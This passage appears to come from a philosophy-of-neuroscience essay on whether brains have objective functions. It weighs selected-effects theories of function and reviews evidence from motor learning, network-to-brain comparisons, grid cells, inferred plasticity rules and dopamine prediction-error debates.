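When light reaches the open eye, a synapse from that eye is active and, if the hypothesis is right, obtains enough of the substance to survive. A rival synapse from the covered eye is less active, gets too little and withdraws. If the experimenter had covered the other eye, the rival would have survived instead. Garson concludes that the surviving synapse has the function of carrying visual information to the rest of the brain, because that activity explains why it survived and its rival did not.

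This conclusion may be too quick, because an equally active synapse that carried no visual information would presumably have survived too. The competition seems to favor activity rather than vision. In monkeys, the connections from the two eyes begin to separate before birth, when there is nothing to see, probably because of spontaneous activity (although researchers disagree about whether competition is responsible for normal development). Garson could reply that the kitten's synapse was active because of what the eye saw. But to explain why seeing matters, rather than just activity, we seem to need the further claim that evolution favored this kind of competition because active inputs usually carry useful information. The synapse's visual function would then be partly derived. This supports Roloff's argument in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*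 that every selected-effects theory needs derived functions.

### Whether synapses have to compete

Garson holds that Hebb's rule, which strengthens a connection when one neuron repeatedly helps to activate another, doesn't create new functions by itself. The synapses must also belong to one population, meaning that the survival of each affects the survival of others, though they don't strictly have to compete.

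Without this restriction, rocks would have functions. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but hardness isn't their function. Garson explains this by saying that each rock erodes independently of the rest. Neander objected that rocks in a pile grind each other down. Garson replies that a rock in a pile affects only its neighbors. A pyramid of ten rocks has 45 possible pairs, but only 18 of them touch, a ratio of 0.4. In a newborn rat, by contrast, several nerve endings compete for each muscle fiber, and within two weeks only one is left, so one ending can succeed only if all the others fail. Garson suggests that a population might need a ratio well above 0.5, or that functions might come in degrees, and admits that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

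The restriction has odd consequences for learning rules. For the neuron whose two inputs have variances of 2 and 1, with weights of (0.6, 0.8) and a learning rate of 0.1, the plain Hebbian rule increases both weights, on average to (0.72, 0.88). Oja's rule moves them to about (0.64, 0.77), so the second weight shrinks even though its input hasn't changed. If the first input fell silent, the second weight would instead grow to about 0.83. The subtraction in Oja's rule makes the synapses compete, and on Garson's theory this could give the winning synapse a function that it wouldn't get from plain Hebbian learning.

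In the network that predicts food, by contrast, light and smell never occur together, so neither weight affects how the other changes. Its synapses don't compete, so Garson's theory would give them no new functions, even though they learned from their errors. If the light and the smell arrived together, they would share one error, and a larger weight on the light would leave less for the weight on the smell to learn. The synapses would then compete. It would be strange if synapses could acquire a function only when two cues arrived together.

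Shea's account doesn't require competition. An outcome is a *stabilized function* of a system if producing it has contributed to the system's evolutionary success, its learning to produce that outcome, or the organism's survival. It is a *task function* if the system also produces it robustly, in response to different inputs and under different conditions. Deliberate design can take the place of stabilization. If a child learns to clap because a parent smiles, the clapping has the function of making the parent smile, whatever happened in evolution.

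On this account, learning could give an animal with the food network the function of finding food, since success or failure in finding it affects what the animal does next. Oja's neuron receives no feedback about the effects of its output, so only evolution could give its rule a function. Garson's and Shea's theories thus seem to fit opposite examples. Shea's is more plausible here, because a result can hardly explain why learning produced it if it made no difference to learning. But Shea assigns functions to the outputs of whole systems, so we need a further argument to infer the objective of a single synapse from the animal's success.

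Researchers also disagree about how common synaptic competition is. Some neuroscientists argue that activity mostly builds new connections where the brain needs them, and point out that the number of synapses in the human brain rises from birth to puberty. Garson replies that growth and elimination can alternate many times, so a rising total doesn't exclude competition. If competition is rare, though, few synapses will gain new functions on Garson's theory, and most of the brain's learned objectives will have to come from feedback or evolution.

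### Flies or small dark things

A frog flicks out its tongue when certain neurons in its eye respond to a passing fly. The same neurons respond to a small dark pellet on a wire. If nearly all the small dark things that frogs met in the past were flies, it is unclear whether the neurons' function is to detect flies or small dark things. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine which of two descriptions is correct if both always applied to the same objects.

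Shea replies that selection is a causal process, and that two properties can occur together without both being causes. Frogs survived because what they caught was nutritious, not because it was small and dark. This is a good reply, but Shea accepts that the function remains indeterminate between catching flies, as a biological group, and catching flying nutritious objects. Neander, who also appeals to selection, gives the corresponding mechanism in toads the function of responding to small, dark, moving things. One could say that the whole reflex has the function of getting food and the detector that of responding to darkness and movement, but then we have to decide which part we are asking about.

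Shea's reply helps with one of the earlier ties between objectives. In the food network, the learning rule improved both F, which depends on the errors in the output, and G, which depends on how close the weights are to (3, 1). Suppose the rule spread because accurate predictions helped animals eat. Weights near (3, 1) helped only when they made predictions accurate. In a generation that found its food elsewhere, a rule that always moved the weights towards (3, 1) would have done harm. Selection therefore favored improving F, and any improvement in G was a by-product.

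A history of selection can't separate F from F³ in this way, because whenever one rises, so does the other. It might in principle separate squared errors from absolute errors, because there is some fact about how much each error harmed the animal's ancestors. Squaring makes an error of 2 four times as bad as an error of 1, while taking the absolute value makes it twice as bad. But the harm would have depended on how hungry the ancestors were and how much other food there was, and there may be no single formula that fits all of these conditions.

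Different histories of selection can also favor different objectives. A rat can learn to press a lever that electrically stimulates the reward centers of its brain. In Shea's terms, learning gives the rat a new task function, even though the behavior helps neither its survival nor its reproduction. We would then have to say which history we mean before asking what the rat's objective is.

### Functions without a maximum

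The heart's function is to pump blood, but not to pump as much blood as possible. An effect counts as a selected effect if the trait did better because of it than the alternatives that actually occurred. If one synapse survived because it was more active than its rivals, it doesn't follow that one twice as active would have been better still. An objective function, however, also scores weight settings that no ancestor ever had.

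A part has what Fuentes calls an efficient function only if it contributes to a goal through an optimal strategy, usually one that trades performance against resources such as energy. Many parts of the body could have ordinary functions without meeting this further condition.

A learning rule can help close the gap. The proof that Oja's rule raises R covers weights that no neuron has ever had, and history might explain why neurons follow the rule. But we would then be identifying R from the mathematics, because a list of past successes wouldn't be enough to work out its formula.

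### Side effects, and capacities of the wrong size

Even if the brain has many selected functions, the ability a researcher studies may not be one of them. In *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, Elber-Dorozko imagines a scientist who has never seen a light bulb and notices that it gives off heat. To explain the heat, she builds the best heater she can, which is a radiator. Both devices warm up when connected to electricity, but the radiator is a poor model of the bulb. The bulb's thin wire and glass make sense only once we know that someone designed it to produce light.

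Chess may be a similar case. Brains didn't evolve to play chess, so Elber-Dorozko thinks it would be astonishing if they worked like Deep Blue, a program engineers built only to play chess. Human players have to use mechanisms that evolved for other things.

An ability can also be too narrow to serve as the objective. Our ancestors benefited from telling zebras from tigers, so this could count as a selected function, but a network trained only on that task might learn to call everything black and white a zebra. People can't use this shortcut, because they must also tell zebras from chessboards and crosswalks. Similarly, the best controller for moving through water would probably resemble a fish, whereas a human swimmer has a body that must also walk. Survival and reproduction, as Brette pointed out, are too broad. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between broader and narrower descriptions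 the grain problem, and Elber-Dorozko accepts that it has no clear-cut solution.

In certain birds, however, two groups of neurons in the brain stem locate a sound by comparing when it reaches each ear, much as a model designed for that one task does. Elber-Dorozko concludes that researchers should choose abilities that plausibly had an optimizing process of their own, and treat origins as evidence alongside anatomy and recordings. This advice also applies to researchers who train networks to recognize objects and compare those networks with neurons. She doesn't claim that origins define what a brain computes, since two systems with different histories can work in the same way.

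One might object that learning, if not evolution, has optimized a chess master's brain for chess through thousands of hours of feedback. Elber-Dorozko replies that new skills rely on existing perceptual and motor abilities, and that we don't yet know how far learning one skill is independent of the rest of the brain. Both points can be correct. On Shea's account, a master's moves could have the function of winning even if the mechanism behind them looks nothing like the best mechanism for winning. But then we can infer much less about the mechanism from the function than defenders of objective functions hope.

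### What the historical view concedes

On the historical view, those who explain brains by what they optimize are right that a brain can have an objective that no part of it computes or represents. Their mathematics is also needed, since only an analysis of the learning rule shows which quantities it improves. But on this view they must also show that the brain has the rule *because* it improves the quantity they name.

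On this view, critics who call objectives observer-relative are right that a brain's present structure doesn't determine its objective. Suppose lightning struck a swamp and by chance assembled a neuron that followed Oja's rule. It would raise R just as an ordinary neuron does, but it would have no function. Piccinini finds this kind of result implausible and argues that if a tiger formed the same way, its stomach would have the function of digesting. Shea accepts that such a creature would have no functions at first, but thinks it would soon acquire some by learning and by keeping itself alive.

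Cao proposes avoiding the problem by identifying a trait's function with what the trait is under selection pressure to do now. Shea's objection to forward-looking theories also counts against this proposal, at least in part. An effect that a trait has yet to produce can't explain why the trait is already there, and almost any effect would be useful in some circumstances.

Searle could accept every historical claim in this account and still deny that selection creates purposes. If a purpose has to be something that somebody values, Garson and Shea could agree with him, because both use "function" descriptively. The historical view is also compatible with much of what Craver says about functions that depend on the investigator's question. Millikan (2021) describes a similar kind of function, the contribution that a part makes to some capacity of a larger system. She regards these functions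 as equally legitimate and often the same as the historical ones.

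## Can brain data tell one objective from another?

Researchers can't rerun the history of selection that might settle what a synapse is for, but they can measure how people move, how neurons respond, and how both change with practice. If a brain's objectives are facts about that brain, some of these measurements should favor one objective over its rivals.

### How people weigh large and small errors

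In the food network, squared errors and absolute errors lead to the same best weights, because the network can reduce every error to zero. When some error is unavoidable, the two objectives can favor different solutions. Suppose a player's darts land 0, 2 or 8 centimeters to the right of where she aims, with probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 percent. To minimize her average squared error, she should aim 3 centimeters to the left of the bullseye, because the mean shift is 3. To minimize her average absolute error, she should aim 2 centimeters to the left, because the median shift is 2. To hit the bullseye as often as possible, she should aim straight at it, because the most common shift is 0. Her aim after long practice is evidence of which objective her learning improves.

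In *The loss function of sensorimotor learning*, Körding and Wolpert (2004) had participants aim a virtual pea shooter and varied how lopsided the scatter of its shots was. They inferred how heavily errors of each size counted from the way people shifted their aim. The penalty rose roughly with the square of the error for small errors but less steeply for large ones, so an occasional wild shot moved people's aim less than squared error predicts.

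*Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning* (Cashaback, McGregor and colleagues, 2017) separated the effects of errors from those of rewards. Participants reached for a target without seeing their hand, while a computer moved a cursor sideways from the hand's true position by a random amount. The shifts were skewed, so the mean shift differed from the most common one. People who saw where the cursor ended up compensated for the mean shift, as squared error predicts. People who learned only whether they had hit the target compensated for the most common shift, which produces the most hits. People who received both kinds of feedback still compensated for the mean, and so kept missing the target, even though they were told to hit it and earned a little money for each hit.

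In one experiment, 30 people each made 2,000 reaches. On reaches without visual feedback, the compensation that minimized squared error was 10 millimeters, and the average participant came within about 1 millimeter of it.

This counts against the view that an objective is just the score an observer chooses, because the experimenters rewarded hits but the participants' learning improved something else. The data also ruled out Cashaback and colleagues' initial hypothesis that people would rely more on rewards when they could see their errors less clearly.

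However, Cashaback and colleagues note that some experiments favor squared error and others an exponent between 1 and 2, so the objective may depend on the task. We can also infer from a player's aim which quantity her learning improves, but not how, because she can minimize squared error without squaring anything. If she corrects her aim by a tenth of each error, it stops drifting when errors to the left and right cancel, which happens at the mean. If she corrects by a fixed amount in the right direction, whatever the size of the error, she ends up near the median.

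### Predicting neurons with trained networks

Few of the objectives theorists propose for brain areas predict anything as simple as where someone will aim, so researchers train artificial networks on an objective and compare the networks' units with neurons.

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) showed monkeys 5,760 images of animals, boats, cars and other objects in many positions, sizes and poses. They recorded from 168 sites in the monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, the highest area of the visual pathway that supports object recognition. The researchers also ran thousands of small networks on the same images. For each network, they measured how accurately its outputs could sort the objects into eight categories, and how well a weighted sum of its outputs predicted each site's response to new images.

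Networks that sorted objects better also predicted neurons' responses better. The correlation was 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen designs and 0.78 among networks from a search for good sorting performance. The networks that sorted best predicted the responses as well as networks from a separate search for good predictions, even though the search for sorting performance used no neural data.

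Yamins and colleagues then built a larger network that matched human accuracy. Its top layer predicted 48.5 percent of the explainable variance at a typical site, nearly twice as much as the best comparison model. Explainable variance is the variation that remains after allowing for noise between presentations of the same image. They also tested whether category labels alone could predict inferotemporal neurons as well as the network did, using a hypothetical observer with perfect access to every label. The labels predicted the neurons better than chance, but clearly less well than the network.

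These results are good evidence that whatever shaped inferotemporal cortex favored responses that help with recognizing objects. They aren't evidence for recognition over rival objectives, because the search for good performers tested only recognition. As Elber-Dorozko points out, a correlation with neurons doesn't by itself show that the brain was optimized for the model's task. The results also provide little evidence about synaptic learning. In the small networks, the search adjusted 57 settings, such as the number of layers, and the filter weights were drawn at random from ranges that some of these settings controlled. This process resembles the evolution of an architecture more than learning within one lifetime.

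Later studies did compare rival objectives. Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, tested how well 224 networks predicted activity in the visual cortex of people looking at photographs. To isolate the effect of the objective, they compared networks that were otherwise as similar as possible. Some learned by contrastive learning, which uses no labels and rewards a network for responding similarly to altered copies of one photograph and differently to different photographs. Others learned to match photographs with captions. Networks with these two objectives predicted brain activity almost equally well, as did networks with very different architectures. The largest and most consistent differences came from the variety of images in the networks' training, which *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026)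 calls their "visual diet".

*What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models* (2021), an earlier comparison of 72 networks, also found that architecture mattered little, but that training tasks differed clearly. Networks trained to categorize objects and networks trained without labels predicted the brain relatively well. This is compatible with the later result, because a few demanding objectives can predict the brain about equally well and still do better than narrower ones.

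Studies of particular brain areas have sometimes found differences between objectives that seem to predict brain data equally well elsewhere. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* (2023) compared networks with the same architecture, trained on the same photographs with either category labels or contrastive learning. The contrastive network better predicted the responses of neurons in the mouse visual cortex. Contrastive learning also uses more heavily altered photographs, which could have explained its advantage, so another network was trained with labels on photographs altered in the same way. It did no better than the ordinary network trained with labels. The contrastive objective itself therefore seems to have made the difference, which makes sense because mice aren't taught category labels.

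*Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* (2024) likewise kept the architecture and images fixed and varied the task. Networks trained on tasks that involve the meaning of a scene best predicted the responses of neurons in V4, which sends much of its output to inferotemporal cortex. For most tasks, V4 corresponded to a later layer of the network than V1 did. But both areas corresponded to the same layer in an untrained network and in networks trained to find edges, solve jigsaw puzzles or locate vanishing points. A proposed objective can therefore predict each area moderately well and still fail because its network doesn't reproduce the order of the areas.

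### Why different objectives predict the same neurons

The ties are partly due to the method of comparison. Suppose one network has two units with responses a and b, and another has two units with responses a + b and a − b. A neuron that responds as 2a + b is a weighted sum of the first network's units, so the first network predicts it perfectly. The second network does too, because 2a + b is also 1.5 times (a + b) plus 0.5 times (a − b). The two networks' units respond differently, but a method that allows any weighted sum can't distinguish the networks. With thousands of units, even networks that differ in more than this may be able to fit the same neurons. Conwell and colleagues suspect that the standard methods are too flexible, since many of their networks predicted the brain equally well despite clear differences in how they represented images.

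Another reason is that different objectives may produce some of the same responses. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025) examined nine networks with the same architecture, each trained on a different task, and broke their activity down into 43,132 dimensions, or patterns of response across images. Most dimensions appeared in only one network and had no counterpart in the brain. The smaller number that appeared in many networks were also the ones that resembled human brain activity. If this is right, a network predicts the brain mainly through the dimensions it shares with networks trained on other objectives, and those dimensions are the least useful for working out which objective the brain has.

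Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle, which holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions, suggests something similar. If several hard visual tasks have overlapping solutions, a network trained on any one of them should resemble the visual system. Researchers could then use any of these networks to model inferotemporal cortex, but they would have difficulty inferring its objective from the resemblance.

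A network can predict brain responses without being trained on any visual task. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* (2026) trained networks only to reproduce brain scans, and they rivaled the best task-trained networks at predicting responses to new images in several visual areas. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021), which covers nine architectures, found, however, that trained networks accounted for 57 percent more of the explainable variance in human inferotemporal cortex than untrained ones. But if training on something else would have improved prediction as much, the improvement from training on a particular task is weak evidence that the task explains the brain.

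### The dispute over grid cells

Grid cells look like a better test because their responses are distinctive. Each of these neurons, found in the entorhinal cortex, fires when a rat is at any of many places that form a triangular lattice across the floor. This pattern plausibly helps with path integration, which means tracking one's position from one's own movements. From 2018 onwards, several groups trained networks on path integration and found units with grid-like responses. These results seemed to show that grid cells exist because they solve this problem well.

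Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained thousands of such networks with different architectures and settings. Most learned to keep track of position, but only a small minority developed grid-like units. Whether grids appeared depended largely on how the network had to report its position. They didn't appear when it had to report a pair of coordinates, or a set of simple bumps of activity, each centered on one place. Adding a ring of inhibition around each bump produced grids, provided that the bumps' width and other settings were also right.

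A short calculation shows why the ring matters. Any pattern across the floor is a sum of waves of different lengths. For a simple bump of width s, the contribution of waves with frequency k is proportional to exp(−k²s²/2), which is greatest for the longest waves, so no particular spacing stands out. If we subtract a second bump twice as wide, with the same total volume, the contribution becomes

exp(−k²s²/2) − exp(−2k²s²).

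This is zero for the longest waves, almost zero for very short ones, and largest for waves about 6.5 times as long as s. If s is 10 centimeters, the target favors waves about 65 centimeters long. A modeler who chooses the width of the bumps therefore largely chooses the grid spacing, so a match with the spacing in rats is not a successful prediction.

Sorscher, Ganguli and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022). They argued that their own earlier theory correctly predicts when grids reliably appear and when they don't. According to the theory, grids need a target that favors a band of wavelengths, as the bump with a ring does, and a restriction, such as keeping the units' activity from going negative, that makes triangular lattices form instead of other patterns. On this account, most of the failures in the thousands of networks confirm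 the theory.

Both sides seem to be partly right. Sorscher and colleagues have a real explanation of when grids appear, so the result isn't an accident. But the explanation supports a much narrower claim than the original one, because path integration alone doesn't predict grids. The grids also depend heavily on the ring of inhibition in the target. That ring is part of the objective, since the network is scored on how well it reproduces the target. The result is therefore evidence about rats only if there are independent reasons to think that the brain has such a target. Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that hippocampal place cells, which are usually taken to supply the target, have rings of this kind. Recordings from place cells can help settle that question.

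In 2023 Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues trained a network on a different objective, which required it to represent locations distinctly and consistently but included no place-cell targets. The network developed several groups of grid cells with different spacings, as the entorhinal cortex has. At least two objectives can therefore produce grid cells. Experiments could still distinguish these objectives by testing what happens to the grids when an animal's place cells change, or when the animal grows up in unusual surroundings.

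### Evidence from learning

Two learning rules can reach the same final weights by different routes, so we should be able to find out more by watching a brain learn than by examining it afterwards. In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020) trained many artificial networks, each with one of four learning rules, including ordinary gradient descent with momentum and feedback alignment. They recorded summary statistics of the weights and activity during training. A classifier could often identify the rule from these statistics alone, even for architectures it had not seen before.

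Activity was more useful than synaptic strengths when the measurements were noisy or covered only some of the units. Nayebi and colleagues suggest that recordings from several hundred neurons, repeated at intervals during learning, might be enough to identify the learning rule. This is encouraging because activity is much easier to record in a brain. But the classifier chose among only four rules, and a brain might use a different one. It also identified only the rule, not the objective, although the networks had learned several different objectives.

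In *Model-based inference of synaptic plasticity rules*, Mehta, Tyulmankov and colleagues (2024) fit a rule to recorded activity instead of choosing one from a short list. They write the change in a synapse as a sum of terms, each a product of powers of the input, the output and the current weight, and adjust the coefficients until a simulated network reproduces the recorded activity. When they tried this on simulated activity from a network that followed Oja's rule, the coefficient of input times output approached 1, the coefficient of output squared times weight approached −1, and the others approached zero. The method stayed accurate with recordings from only half of the neurons, but performed poorly when the data were both sparse and noisy. It also assumes that the researchers know the network's wiring.

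If researchers could recover a rule this precisely from a real brain, they could work out mathematically which quantities it improves. For Oja's rule, they could reject output variance and accept variance divided by squared length. But so far, Mehta and colleagues have recovered Oja's rule only from simulations. Their biological data are the choices 18 fruit flies made between two odors as each odor's chance of reward changed. The best-fitting rule strengthened synapses whose input was active when a reward arrived and made every synapse decay in proportion to its strength. A rule without decay fitted clearly worse.

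The purpose of the decay is still unknown. A penalty of w² on strong synapses would produce a decay proportional to w, so the decay might save energy. It might instead help the fly forget odors that no longer lead to food. An experimenter could try to distinguish these purposes by raising some flies where rewards change quickly and others where they change slowly. If the decay is for forgetting, flies that can adjust its rate should have faster decay where rewards change quickly. If the rate were the same in both groups, that would suggest either that the decay isn't for forgetting or that flies can't adjust its rate, which evolution might have fixed long ago.

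The same work also bears on whether flies compare rewards with what they expect. A rule that included expected reward fitted most flies better than one with reward alone, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.067).

### What changes when monkeys learn new objects

*Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* compares changes in the brain with changes in networks that learn the same task. Three monkeys learned to distinguish eight objects, including a bear, a car and a chair, in 800 images that varied the objects' position, size and background. The researchers then recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of these monkeys and three others without this training as they passively viewed new images of the objects.

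The study tested the proposal that inferotemporal cortex stays the same in adults and that only the areas that receive its output change with learning. Human behavior had seemed to fit this well. *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?* (2023) combined fixed visual representations with simple reward-driven rules, and some of the combinations predicted surprisingly well how people learn new objects. But in the trained monkeys, the median selectivity of recording sites for particular objects was 63 percent higher than in untrained monkeys, and a simple classifier could distinguish the objects about 23 percent better from the trained monkeys' neurons. These changes were much smaller than the improvement in the monkeys' behavior, so most of the learning probably happened elsewhere.

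The researchers then trained 660 artificial networks on the monkeys' images. Of these, 208 recognized objects about as accurately as the monkeys, and 59 of the 208 also matched the neural changes on all three of the study's measures. These 59 networks also predicted changes that the researchers had not used to select them. For example, training made an object's position and size easier to read from the monkeys' neurons, though neither affected the rewards. There was no clear change for the object's rotation. The 59 networks reproduced this pattern best. Bialek asks for this sort of independent prediction, and it makes a lucky match much less likely.

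Even so, the study doesn't single out an objective. Before the monkeys' task, some of the networks had learned from labeled photographs and others had learned without labels, and both kinds were about equally likely to match. The researchers had expected learning without labels to fit better, since monkeys rarely receive labels. Three training procedures also did about equally well, but all three used gradient descent to improve recognition of the eight objects. The matches show that improving recognition throughout a network is enough to produce changes like those in the monkeys, but a rule with another objective might also have produced them.

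The study also compared different monkeys, three in each group, rather than the same monkeys before and after training. The differences were larger than expected from individual variation, but the study can't show how any one brain changed from day to day, which would be most useful for identifying its learning rule.

### An experiment that could refute an objective

An experimenter can tell two objectives apart by finding surroundings in which they require opposite changes. Suppose a neuron receives a light signal with a variance of 4 and an independent smell signal with a variance of 1, both centered on zero, and its weights on light and smell are (0.5, 0.5). Suppose the amount of food, measured relative to its average, always equals the smell signal. If the neuron learns to predict food better, the gradient is (−2, 0.5), so the weight on the light should fall and the weight on the smell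 should rise. If the neuron follows Oja's rule, its weights change on average in the direction (1.375, −0.125), which strengthens the light. A small step in this second direction makes the prediction of food worse, and a small step along the prediction gradient lowers the quantity that Oja's rule improves. A reliable measurement of the average change would therefore refute at least one of the two objectives.

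If food instead followed the light, the prediction gradient would be (2, −0.5). Oja's rule would change the weights as before, but the change would now improve the prediction too. An experimenter who used only these surroundings could record from the neuron for years without telling the objectives apart. Many comparisons between networks and brains may have the same problem, because learning from photographs of everyday scenes improves performance on many objectives at once.

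If an objective failed this test in a real brain, a theorist could blame something else, such as a hidden penalty on energy use, an unsuitable architecture or the wrong choice of neurons. The experiment refutes only the combination of the objective and the assumptions about these other factors, so researchers also need to check the assumptions separately.

### What a tie between objectives means

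Two objectives can fit all the data we have and still predict different results in other surroundings. In that case, their equal fit shows only that we lack the data to choose between them, and it doesn't support the view that objectives are observer-relative. Before Barlow examined the museum's insects, many theories of the eye fit the data equally well, but lens width already followed the square root of head size. Missing data is probably also why several objectives fit inferotemporal cortex equally well, at least in part. These objectives differ enough that some training conditions should distinguish them, but none of the monkeys in these studies learned under conditions chosen to do that.

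No data can distinguish some other objectives, such as average squared error and the cube of that average. The critics are right that a theorist who picks one of these says nothing more about the brain. But this leaves the theorist little to choose, and the data from people who saw their errors still rule out absolute error and the number of hits, whatever an observer prefers.

A harder case is a pair of objectives that always agreed in the environment where a species evolved and differ only in the laboratory. The experiment can then show which quantity the learning rule improves, but it may not show which one the rule was selected for. Selection never acted on a difference between them unless, as Shea argues about the frog's flies, only one of the two contributed causally to the rule's selection. The result could therefore satisfy a defender of implicit objectives but not a defender of selected-effect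 functions.

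## Does anything in the brain carry the objective or its error?

Much of the dispute over implicit objectives assumes that no neuron represents what learning improves. We know this is true of Oja's neuron because we can write down everything in the model. It is much less certain for real brains, where researchers have found several signals that behave like errors.

### Dopamine and the reward prediction error

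The best-known candidate is dopamine, a chemical that neurons in the midbrain release across large parts of the brain. According to the leading theory, brief changes in these neurons' firing carry a reward prediction error. The theory comes from temporal difference learning, an algorithm in which a learner estimates the value V of each situation, or state. A state's value is the total reward the learner can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. When the learner moves from state s to state s′ and receives a reward r, the error is

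δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where γ, the discount factor, sets how much less a reward counts if it comes one step later.

Suppose a monkey has learned to assign a value of 0.6 to a tone. It hears the tone and then receives juice worth 1, with no further reward to come. If γ is 0.9, the error is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.6 = 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the tone's value rises to 0.64, so the next error is 0.36. Over repeated trials, the error shrinks toward zero as the value approaches 1. If the juice had not arrived when the tone's value was 0.6, the error would have been −0.6. Errors can also occur before any juice arrives. If a light with a value of 0.3 comes before the tone, the error when the tone sounds is 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.24.

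δ is not the value of long-run reward, the objective that theorists often say this kind of learning maximizes. A monkey that always gets the 1 unit of juice it expects has an error of zero, and so does a monkey that always gets the 10 units it expects. A neuron that fired in proportion to r would at least carry a sample of the objective, like the reward that REINFORCE broadcasts, but δ is an error signal because the expectation has been subtracted.

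The estimate V comes closer to being the objective's value. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026) proposes a possible circuit in which the sensory cortex supplies the cue, the ventral striatum carries V, and dopamine carries δ, which adjusts the connections between the two regions. If this is right, some neurons represent an estimate of long-run reward. But the estimate can be wrong, as it was when the tone's value was 0.6 and the juice was worth 1. The learning rule also doesn't keep or discard synaptic changes according to whether V goes up, so V doesn't have the role that F had in the program that tried nearby weights.

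*Subjective functions* describes temporal difference learning as optimizing the average of δ², which is only approximately right. The change in the light's value depends on the tone's value, with a slope of 0.9, but the change in the tone's value doesn't depend on the light's. So this rule, like Oja's, isn't the ordinary gradient of any function. It does make the estimates more accurate, though. The true values are 1 for the tone and 0.9 for the light. If the monkey's estimates are off by a for the light and b for the tone, then a² + b² changes on average at a rate proportional to −(a² − 0.9ab + b²), which is never positive. Learning therefore brings the estimates closer to the true values, even though nothing in the brain holds those values. So the same system can have an error signal, δ, and an implicit objective, the accuracy of its estimates.

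### Evidence that dopamine carries the error

*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) recounts how Schultz, Dayan and Montague used recordings from macaques to argue in 1997 that dopamine neurons signal errors in reward prediction. Between 55 and 80 percent of the dopamine neurons fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted a reward. Their firing didn't change when a fully expected reward arrived, and it fell when an expected reward failed to come.

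Later experiments tested whether the signal causes learning, which this match doesn't show. If a rat already knows that a light predicts food, and a tone then accompanies the light, the rat learns little about the tone. δ explains this effect, called blocking, because the food is no longer a surprise. In 2013 Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons, and the rats learned about the cue that would otherwise have been blocked. In other experiments, briefly inhibiting dopamine neurons had the effect of a negative error.

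Dudhabhate and Costa also list findings that the original theory doesn't explain. Many dopamine neurons don't carry anything like δ, and those that do mostly project to the nucleus accumbens, a part of the ventral striatum. Even there, dopamine rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. This could still be an error signal if value climbs faster and faster near the reward. It is harder to explain why some dopamine neurons respond when one reward replaces another of similar size, or why dopamine contributes to learning when there is no reward at all. Some researchers therefore propose that dopamine carries errors in predicting what will happen, not just how good it will be. If they are right, dopamine is still an error signal, but it serves a different objective from the one in the original theory.

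### The challenge from retrospective learning

An animal could also learn about rewards by looking back after each one and working out which cues came before it more often than chance would predict. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) propose in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* that dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning in this way. They call their model ANCCR (pronounced "anchor").

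Jeong and colleagues tested the two theories against each other in eleven ways by measuring dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of mice. In one test, mice new to laboratory tasks received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. The prediction error should be largest at first and shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar there. Instead, the dopamine response grew in every mouse. In another test, mice learned that a tone predicted sugar, and then the sugar stopped. The tone kept triggering dopamine release long after the mice had stopped licking in anticipation. They also suppressed dopamine between the second of two cues and the reward. All of these mice still learned, although temporal difference learning predicted that they would learn nothing.

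The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* replies with a 2020 experiment that used virtual reality to teleport mice closer to a reward or further away. Dopamine rose briefly after a jump forwards and fell briefly after a jump backwards. If dopamine carried value itself, it should have stayed high after a forward jump, since the mouse was still near the reward. The brief responses are therefore strong evidence that the signal carries a change in expectation. Jeong and colleagues had claimed that ANCCR reproduces the result, but the article disputes this, citing a run of their code.

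*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) tested the theories with extra rewards. Mice first learned that an odor predicted water 75 percent of the time. Two groups then received the same amount of extra water, one without warning and the other after a new odor. The original odor preceded the same share of the water in both groups, so a theory that only works backwards from the water to the odor should predict the same result for both. But only the mice that received water without warning licked less in response to the original odor, and their dopamine response to it also fell further than the other group's.

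Temporal difference learning can explain this if waiting between odors also has a value. Suppose waiting is worth 0.1 and the odor moves the mouse to a state worth 0.7. With a discount factor of 0.9, the error is 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.53. If water delivered without an odor raises the value of waiting to 0.4, the same odor produces an error of 0.23. When an odor precedes every water delivery, waiting stays nearly worthless and the original odor keeps its effect.

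This explanation depends on how mice divide their time into states. Qian and colleagues tried one version in which mice time the whole interval perfectly, and it wrongly predicts a smaller response in both groups. They also show that artificial networks trained on temporal difference errors develop states similar to those in the version they chose, without anyone designing them. This partly answers the objection that they chose a convenient version. The commentary *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025) concludes that the results reaffirm the prediction error theory.

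*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) calls that conclusion premature. If mice treat all odors that come before water as alike, then water announced by another odor still follows "an odor", which could protect what they learned about the original one. Each theory can be reconciled with the experiment by adding an assumption about how mice classify events. Jeong and colleagues complain that the freedom to choose states makes temporal difference learning unfalsifiable at present, but the same objection applies to their own theory if its defenders add generalization between odors only after seeing the data.

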